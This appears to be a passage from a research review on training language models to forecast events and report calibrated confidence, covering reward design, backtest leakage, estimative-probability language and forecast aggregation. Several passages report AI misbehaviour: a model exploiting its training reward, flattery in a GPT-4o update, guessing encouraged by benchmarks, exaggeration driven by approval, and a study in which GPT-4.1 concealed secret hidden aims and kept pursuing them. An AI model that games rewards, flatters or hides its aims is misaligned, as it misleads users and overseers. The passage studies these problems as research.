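The reward also applies to the whole answer, so bad reasoning that happens to produce a good estimate gets the same credit as good reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that scoring against a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes that outcome.

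A small change to the algorithm can also undo the incentive for honesty. The standard version, called GRPO, takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model gives two answers, 95% and 100%, about events that happen 95% of the time. Without the division, the 100% answer is about 0.001 above average when the event happens and 0.049 below when it doesn't. The rare losses outweigh the frequent gains, so the model learns to answer 95%. With the division, the 100% answer gets +1 in 95% of cases and -1 in the rest, so the model learns to answer 100%.

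Turtel and colleagues observed this overconfidence. With the standard version and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. Removing the division reduced this to 7.9%, but the resulting model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable text.

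### What the reward teaches

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This teaches nothing about confidence, since a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model had good reason to believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

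reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If the model states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. If it states 100%, it loses a full point in the 30% of cases where it is wrong, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, a model that states the true chance p gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true chance.

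The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive a perfect score of zero. Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score doesn't work here, because its penalties have no limit. If an answer had a 50% chance of being correct, stating that confidence honestly would bring an average penalty of 0.69, while correctness would add only 0.5 on average. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Yes/no forecasting avoids this problem, because the model states only a probability and can't choose an easier answer.

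Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, here the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

| Reward in training | Told to analyse its uncertainty? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
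|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With Brier penalty | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With Brier penalty | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The instruction to analyse uncertainty helped a little, and training with the penalty helped far more. This is the cleanest comparison so far between telling a model to be careful and scoring it on whether it was. After training with the penalty, the model also gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones about 69% of the time. After training on correctness alone, the figure was 50%, which is chance. In mathematics, the penalty reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. However, these questions all have known answers, and noticing a missing paragraph may be easier for a model than judging how uncertain an election is.

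### Results on real events

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. They gave the models news headlines from before each forecast date and compared the models' forecasts with those of OpenAI's o1 and with the market's prices.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
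| Best trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best model trained on at least 100,000 questions, most of them machine-written. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. Some of the further improvement to 0.190 probably came from combining seven answers, which tends to improve forecasts without any training.

Calibration seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. If the calibration gaps were similar at every confidence level, squaring them would give a calibration term of about 0.008 before training and 0.004 after. That reduction would account for about 0.004 of the total gain of 0.025. The rest would come from better resolution, which a simple correction formula can't provide. This estimate is rough, and calibration's share could be larger if the gaps were uneven.

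The trained model was clearly less accurate than the market, but its forecasts contained some information that prices lacked. In a simulation where it bought or sold one share on every question, it made $52 on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market price implied a chance between 40% and 60%.

Yes/no questions are inefficient for training because a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore generated questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, that have short free-form answers. One model wrote three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and 52,183 of the 745,000 questions remained after another model checked them.

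Chandak and colleagues then found a weakness in Damani and colleagues' reward. On a hard question where the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being correct, giving that guess with 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average (p²), barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding another point for a correct answer raises the guess's average reward to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The model also became more accurate, because the new reward encouraged it to look for unlikely answers that might be right.

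The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was correct on 33% of 302 questions from May to August 2025. Its combined score for accuracy and confidence was better than that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times as large. But GPT-OSS-120B did much better on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

Chandak and colleagues also published examples of how the model's answers changed during training. One question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. Before training, the model gave a 95% chance to Kristi Noem, whom the news articles mentioned. Late in training, it took into account that the question's background described a directive from the secretary of state, and it gave Marco Rubio, the correct answer, a 70% chance. On a question about new American tariffs, it never gave the right country, but its confidence in its wrong answers fell from 85%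 to 30%. A teacher would want both changes from a student, but examples like these can't show what caused the average improvement.

Newer systems also learn to search for information themselves. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model on Polymarket questions with market prices between 10% and 90%, which excludes the easy ones. The model forecasts 7 to 90 days before each question resolves, and its reward is one minus its Brier score. All the test questions resolve after the last training question, which keeps their outcomes out of the training.

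Training that starts with reward alone can also work poorly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained only by reinforcement learning learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. Its developers had to train it on written examples of scientific argument before using reinforcement learning.

### Reviewing past forecasts in words

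After each result, a human forecaster can review what she wrote, work out where she went wrong, and decide what to do differently. Kacholia tested the closest machine equivalent, which changes a model's prompt rather than its parameters, on nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. After every five or ten forecasts, the model received its predictions and reasons, the actual outcomes, a summary of what had happened, and its Brier score. It wrote a critique, and a separate call to the model rewrote the forecasting prompt in response. After 87 questions, Kacholia compared the first and last prompts on 49 new questions.

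No model improved significantly. GPT-4o-mini got significantly worse, by 0.061 with reviews every five questions and 0.041 with reviews every ten. Its revised prompts had raised its forecasts by 6 to 9 percentage points across all questions. Performance got worse in 13 of the 17 comparisons, but these are not independent because they all used the same test questions. The prompts also grew by about 7% with each revision, as the models kept adding advice that didn't help.

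The test was so small that it could have missed a benefit as large as the one people get from training. A gain of 6–12% would change the score here by about 0.015 to 0.03, which many of the comparisons could not reliably detect. The design also suggests why reviewing might fail. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70% would see her average score over five questions vary by about 0.08 through luck alone. A model that looks for lessons in so few results will mostly find explanations for luck, which then become rules in the next prompt. Reinforcement learning is subject to the same luck, but it makes only a small adjustment each time, so the errors cancel out over thousands of questions.

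### Backtests that leak the answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backtesting, in which a system forecasts past events whose outcomes it should not know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the system can learn those outcomes.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and in 2025 a researcher tests a model on questions that already have answers. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be included only if she had died and the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions and at least 10% of those in another dataset. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of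 the test. Turtel and colleagues did this by limiting their test to questions originally scheduled to close by then.

Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because reporters cover what happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its questions correctly.

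Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Pages can be edited without their dates changing, and today's ranking methods reflect what later became important. Instead of live search, Chandak and colleagues used frozen monthly copies of news sites and excluded anything from the last month before each question's answer date.

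Finally, the model itself may know about events after its stated cutoff. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling it to ignore them isn't reliable, because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasons into separate claims, checking the date of each, and using only those that pass.

Leaked answers in a test make a forecaster look better than it is. When they appear in training questions, they can also make a model worse at forecasting, because it learns to look for them. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained their own answers, and training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

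Researchers disagree about whether repeated training on the same questions causes a similar problem. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in date order, because further passes led it to memorize outcomes. Chandak and colleagues made five passes, found no notable difference between date order and random order, and still improved results on later events. Their questions were more varied and had many more possible answers, which may have made memorizing less useful. The safest test still uses only questions that open after training ends. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that finished training by 25 August 2026 and was tested only on markets that opened on or after 31 August.

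### Too few separate events, and mostly short ones

Thousands of questions may provide far fewer separate lessons because their outcomes can be related. Three of the five events that Kacholia's models most wrongly dismissed concerned the same decision. The models gave low probabilities to Google Maps, Apple Maps and the National Weather Service adopting the name "Gulf of America", but all three adopted it, so these errors were closer to one mistake than three. If every pair of outcomes in a set of 1,000 questions had a correlation of 0.05, their average would be no more reliable than that of about 20 independent questions.

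When many questions share a cause, a forecaster can also win by gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on a toss-up election. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain, so she scores either 0 or 1. Her expected score is 0.50, twice as bad, but if enough gamblers enter, one of them will probably finish first. Paleka and colleagues point out that a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty in someone who wants the best expected score, and a developer may want first place instead.

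Easy questions also lower the score, so Li and colleagues recommend comparing each model with a forecaster who knows only the base rate for each category of question. A model that has seen human forecasts, in its training text or through search, can match people by copying those forecasts.

The training questions also tend to resolve quickly. A developer can use only events that happened after the model's cutoff and before today, which rules out most long-range questions. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the median forecast horizon is 8 days in training and 6 in testing. The machine-written questions in *Belief-State Management* resolve within three to seven days. A forecaster looking a week ahead can often do well by noticing what officials have already scheduled, but this won't help much in predicting whether a government will survive for three years. Paleka and colleagues note that sorting the questions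 by date doesn't solve this problem.

Chandak and colleagues looked for signs of long-range skill by checking whether the model's forecasts up to 2028 were logically consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 100%. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures in their main text, but 15% and 4% in their detailed table. The model also became less consistent on the test with opposites. Consistency can't establish accuracy, since someone who assigns 50% to both an event and its opposite passes that test perfectly.

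Skill may not even carry over between kinds of short-range question. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 yes/no questions, it hardly improved on free-form ones, and training on free-form questions alone did not improve its yes/no forecasts. The model needed training on both kinds to improve at both. Calibration carried over better, since forecasting practice also improved it on tests of factual knowledge and science.

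### Method or function

Models improve with scored feedback, at least on short-range forecasts and questions with known answers. Models that receive scores on thousands of outcomes forecast better than the same models without them. Copying the human method of practice has been less successful. Kacholia's experiment followed it closely, with a critique of each batch and a resolution to do better, and found no benefit.

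Reinforcement learning may have a human counterpart, though. A weather forecaster who has made thousands of rain forecasts may not be able to explain why she gives a 70% chance today and not 80%. If her skill comes mostly from repetition, the way she learned may be closer to reinforcement learning than to written review. A fair test would give the reviewing model the kind of record that helped Benson and Önkal's football forecasters, showing how often events happened at each probability it stated, and would base that record on hundreds of forecasts instead of five.

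Developers should also check whether they need to retrain the model. Xu et al. call for comparisons between training on a proper score and using a separate program to correct the model's confidence afterwards, with the same data and computing budget. Damani and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence. On the original task, a second model trained to predict when the first would be right reduced calibration error to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the Brier reward. On other tasks, the figures were 0.24 and 0.21. The reward did better in both cases, but its advantage over the second model was much smaller than its advantage over the instruction to think about uncertainty.

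## Calibrated honesty: saying what one believes with the confidence one has

Training on scored outcomes can bring a model's stated probabilities closer to how often events happen, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reports its own view. A report is honest if it gives the confidence the speaker actually has, even when that confidence is too high or too low. Calibrated honesty also requires the confidence to match how often such statements prove true.

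A physician who is sincerely 90% sure of her diagnoses but right only 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. Urging her to be more candid would not improve her calibration, because she already says what she thinks.

A diagnostic program that gives every patient with a certain cough a 10% chance of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated if 10% of such patients have it. It is also honest if the cough is its only evidence. But if it has processed an X-ray that makes one patient's pneumonia nearly certain, the program conceals that finding by reporting 10%, even though its calibration record could look the same as in the first case.

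A forecasting system that repeats a prediction market's 80% when its own evidence suggests 60% is harder to judge. The copied forecasts will be well calibrated if the market is. They may also be honest, since a system with good reason to trust the market can adopt its price as an overall view, as an analyst may defer to a better-informed colleague. But the 80% misleads a user who takes it for an independent opinion. Suppose the market and the system have separate evidence, and the odds were even before either was considered. Their combined evidence gives odds of 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is 86%. A user who thinks both sources reached 80% independently would multiply 4 by 4 and get 94%. The system could prevent this by reporting the market price, its own estimate and the combined figure separately.

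### Putting confidence into words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

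Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the meanings of phrases that express probability. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that these distinctions were too sharp for their inexact data. The second version started from the numbers and had five levels between impossibility and certainty. They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", objected that many readers take in only a general impression and would miss the precision. Kent agreed that many readers do this, though he deplored it.

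Today ODNI's directive ICD 203 sets seven probability bands, each with two permitted terms. The table compares some of these bands with Kent's chart and with how the public reads the words. The last column comes from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gives the survey's medians and spreads.

| Term | Kent's chart | ICD 203 | Public's median reading |
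|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% ± 11 |
| Probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 70% ± 15 |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 50% ± 5 |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 20% ± 15 |
| Improbable | 20–40% | 20–45% | 10% ± 18 |

The typical reader takes "improbable" to mean 10%, half the lowest figure that ICD 203 allows for it, so an analyst can follow the directive exactly and still leave readers with the wrong number. "Probable" causes less confusion, and Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also reports general agreement on that word and much disagreement on others.

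The same problem arises in medicine. European drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users. A patient who takes the word in its everyday sense will greatly overestimate the risk. A surgeon who calls a complication "unlikely" may mean 2%, while the patient assumes something like the survey's 20%. Saying "2 in 100 patients" avoids the misunderstanding.

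A single probability also leaves out how good the evidence is. An analyst who knows of 10 comparable cases, 7 of which ended in a coup, would give the same 70% estimate as one who knows of 1,000, 700 of which did. If the next three cases all end without a coup, the first analyst's estimate falls to 54% and the second's hardly changes. ICD 203 therefore separates likelihood, the chance of the event, from confidence, which describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two in a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

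Analysts must also explain their confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, the mistaken October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviewers to check how reports express uncertainty.

### How models read the same words

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with human survey answers on 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human median.

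Newer models do fairly well on a similar test. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave for eleven expressions with pooled results from 20 human studies. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human figure averages over some people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others who take it to mean about even. Models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher numbers than people did, so a reader may take a model's "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance than the model would assign to it.

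Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. Leading models usually got close to the original number, but a few models did no better than chance. These tests cover words on their own, and a model that reads "likely" as 70% might still use it for claims that are true half the time. Petridis and colleagues also describe work by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true, an effect much larger than in people. It would be safer to have the model give a number and the scaffold add the matching word from a fixed table.

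Numerical confidence can be ambiguous too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) asked four models to answer forecasting questions with yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. On geopolitics, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40. A score that high is impossible if the model was at least 50% sure of each answer it chose. Correct answers would then score at most 0.25 and wrong ones at most 1, so the average could be at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

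The likely explanation is that "confidence" had two meanings. In Karkar and Chopra's formula, it is the probability of "yes". In one example, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.85, evidently meaning that it is 85% sure of "no". The formula would give this correct answer an error of 0.72 instead of 0.02. In another example, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like the probability of "yes". The high calibration errors in this study are therefore poor evidence that the models were overconfident.

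### What could count as a model's belief

We can call a report honest or dishonest only if there is a belief to compare it with. In a language model, there are three obvious places to look for one.

The first is the probability the model gives to its own words. Before writing each word fragment, it calculates a probability for every possible fragment. On a multiple-choice question, we can read off the probability it gives to "A". These probabilities are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, which scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next fragment. If it gave 90% to continuations that occurred 70% of the time, a simple adjustment would improve its score, so training tends to remove such errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice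 questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

But these are probabilities of text, and text can be wrong. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model can give it a high probability. A model can also divide its probability among several ways of phrasing one answer. Once it has written an argument for A, it may give "A" nearly 100% simply because the preceding text leads to that answer.

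A model with calibrated probabilities can still make a misleading statement. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it could reasonably assign each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But if it must answer, it picks one date and may state it without expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

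The second candidate is the confidence the model states when asked. It is easy to get for any question, but it is only more generated text. Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence implied by word probabilities. They also cite an experiment by Tanneru and others in which models nearly always stated close to maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right. Training can reduce this problem, as it did when Damani and colleagues rewarded calibrated confidence.

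Finally, we can check whether the answers stay the same when we repeat or reword the question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which shows that it had no reliable answer, however sure each one sounded. Stability is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it under every wording.

If a model's stated confidence is 95% but it gives the same answer in only 6 of 10 attempts, there is no agreed rule for deciding which figure is its belief. We have a similar problem with people, and we usually look for a pattern. We could reasonably say that a system believes something with 60% confidence if its stated confidence stays near 60% however we ask, fits its answers to related questions, and matches its behavior, such as whether it checks again before taking an irreversible step.

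A model's descriptions of itself can be a weak guide to its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give in when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did, where 1 would be perfect. Showing a model the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have been describing how AI assistants usually behave. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" could be equally generic, though confidence in a particular answer differs from a prediction of one's own conduct. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which both models' answers to questions and their internal activity carried some information about whether the models were right.

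### Testing whether the answers fit together

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten tests of whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another. In the simplest, the forecaster gives the chance that an event will happen and, in a separate query, the chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning an election and is willing to bet on it. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first party wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. She would spend $1.20 and collect at most $1, so whoever sold her the tickets is sure to profit. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in this way. On their scale, answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its opposite score 0.01,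 which is the threshold for failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.06 because an error of the same size changes the odds more near 0 or 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed the test with opposites on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions written from news articles. It also failed more than half the time when the second question only reworded the first.

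A different check was a better guide to accuracy. The forecaster gives the probability of A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability of both. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. Across the forecasters tested, inconsistency on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the check with opposites. This check is also harder to pass without any knowledge, since answering 50% to everything passes the check with opposites but fails this one, because 50% of 50% is 25%. However, the number of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

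Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program used, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

Consistency tests can still help expose a report that doesn't match the rest of a system's view. Suppose a system copies a market's 80% chance that a bill will become law. When we ask it questions that no market covers, it gives a 60% chance that a committee will approve the bill, a 90% chance that the bill will become law if approved, and a 15% chance if not. These answers imply a 60% chance that the bill will become law (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). The mismatch shows that the system didn't derive the 80% from its other answers. It doesn't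 prove dishonesty, since the system may have failed to apply the market's information to the other questions.

### What pulls reports away from beliefs

When people's ratings shape an assistant's training, raters who can't check an answer may reward how convincing it sounds. Petridis and colleagues describe research by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer, whether or not it was right. If raters react the same way, they will teach a model to write long, confident explanations.

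People may also reward agreement. An analyst who writes "I think this was an attack; how likely is that?" might get a higher figure than one who asks neutrally about the same evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A user can test for flattery by asking the question three times, with her opinion, with the opposite opinion and with none. If the estimate follows the opinion, she learns little from it about the evidence.

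Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests are another cause. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Suppose two models can both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70. A developer who wants a high place on the leaderboard will prefer the model that guesses.

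Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This is positive only when p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering, compared with 0 for abstaining.

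| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and ends at −20, while the candid model still scores 60. The rule also penalizes sincere overconfidence. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right will answer, but if it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

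Kalai and colleagues' case is theoretical; they did not train a model under this rule. The rule also gives less information than a probability, because an answer shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold. Testing the same model at several thresholds would reveal more. Abstaining is also often the wrong response for an analyst. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. If an analyst thinks the chance of an attack on an embassy is about 40%, a minister deciding whether to evacuate needs that estimate, and an answer of "I don't know" would withhold it.

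### Training models to admit faults

A model may also have information about its own conduct that it doesn't disclose. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it told the truth when the user asked whether its answer had been correct.

They then gave the model longer tasks, with secret instructions to pursue a second aim and conceal it. In one task it had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. When questioned directly, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden aim. The retrained model almost always did, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the retrained model still pursued the hidden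 aims, about as successfully as before.

The hidden aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to reveal something it could read. An aim or habit acquired during training may not be written down anywhere. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests a small add-on that makes a retrained model describe what it has learned. The add-on detected all seven implanted behaviours, while an earlier method missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false reports but did not eliminate them, so an auditor would still have to check each report against what the model does.

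Models can sometimes report a large change in themselves without being trained to confess. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 in a way that made it broadly harmful and then reversed the effect. The harmful version rated itself significantly more harmful than the original and corrected versions rated themselves.

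This can be reconciled with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour poorly, because noticing a broad change is easier than predicting how often one will give in to a user under particular conditions. They also trained a model on its own behavioural record. It learned some narrow self-predictions, but the improvement did not carry over widely, and the training changed the behaviour it was predicting. A model trained to disclose its knowledge may therefore still be unable to estimate its own reliability, so users need its scored record to judge that.

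### Does a proper score make a system honest?

A strictly proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. Training a system on such a score makes it honest only if its report affects nothing but the score, and then only about the final probability. If a market's 80% is more accurate than the system's own 60%, the score rewards reporting 80%, whether or not the system discloses where the figure came from.

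Most reports have other effects. Suppose users like good news, and a system gains 0.002 points of approval for every percentage point it adds to the chance of success. If it believes the chance is q, its expected reward from reporting p, leaving out the part it can't influence, is

0.2p − (p − q)².

This is highest when p = q + 0.1. A system that believes 60% does best by reporting 70%, which worsens its Brier score by 0.01 but raises its approval by 0.02. The Brier penalty is tiny when the report is close to the system's belief, so even a slight benefit from exaggeration will shift the report. A larger penalty would reduce the shift without removing it.

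A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Imagine that a bank has a 20% chance of collapse if a trusted system forecasts 0%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.6 points because depositors withdraw their money. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 50%, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst of any forecast. The best expected score, 0.20, comes from forecasting either 0% or 100%, and forecasting 100% raises the chance of collapse to 80%.

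Developers can avoid this incentive in training by scoring only forecasts that nobody could have acted on, as backtests do, but then the system gets no practice with reports that have consequences. Many assessments are never scored. For these, approval from a supervisor or customer may be the only reward, and it can encourage the system to write what the reader hoped to hear.

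## Combining forecasts and arguing the other side

Most of the practices so far apply to one analyst or one model at a time. An organization can also average several people's forecasts, let them discuss the question as a team, or appoint someone to argue against the favoured view.

Averaging is the simplest of these. Suppose two forecasters say 60% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, while 70% scores 0.49. The gain is 0.01 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 10 percentage points from their mean. Unless the forecasters all agree, averaging therefore scores better than picking one at random would on average. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, and the gain may be small.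 *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) suggests that crowds have their reputation partly because people pay selective attention to their striking successes.

Averaging forecasts gives little weight to a decisive fact that only one forecaster knows. If nine forecasters say 50% and a tenth, who knows that a court has already ruled, says 95%, the average is 54.5%. In a team, the tenth forecaster can tell the others about the ruling. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, and that putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams improved both further.

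The project also tested ways of combining forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which some volunteers traded in a prediction market and others stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once a program gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the calibration of the result.

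Discussion can also spread a mistake, especially if a confident person speaks first and others keep their doubts to themselves. A devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue the other side, can raise objections without seeming disloyal. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups seeking consensus. But someone who sincerely disagrees may be more useful. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people produced more original ideas when facing a sincere dissenter than when facing someone assigned to disagree.

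### Correlated errors

Averaging works by cancelling errors, so it helps less when everyone makes the same ones. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The second term shrinks as forecasters join, but the first does not. The table gives the remaining variance as a multiple of σ².

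| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

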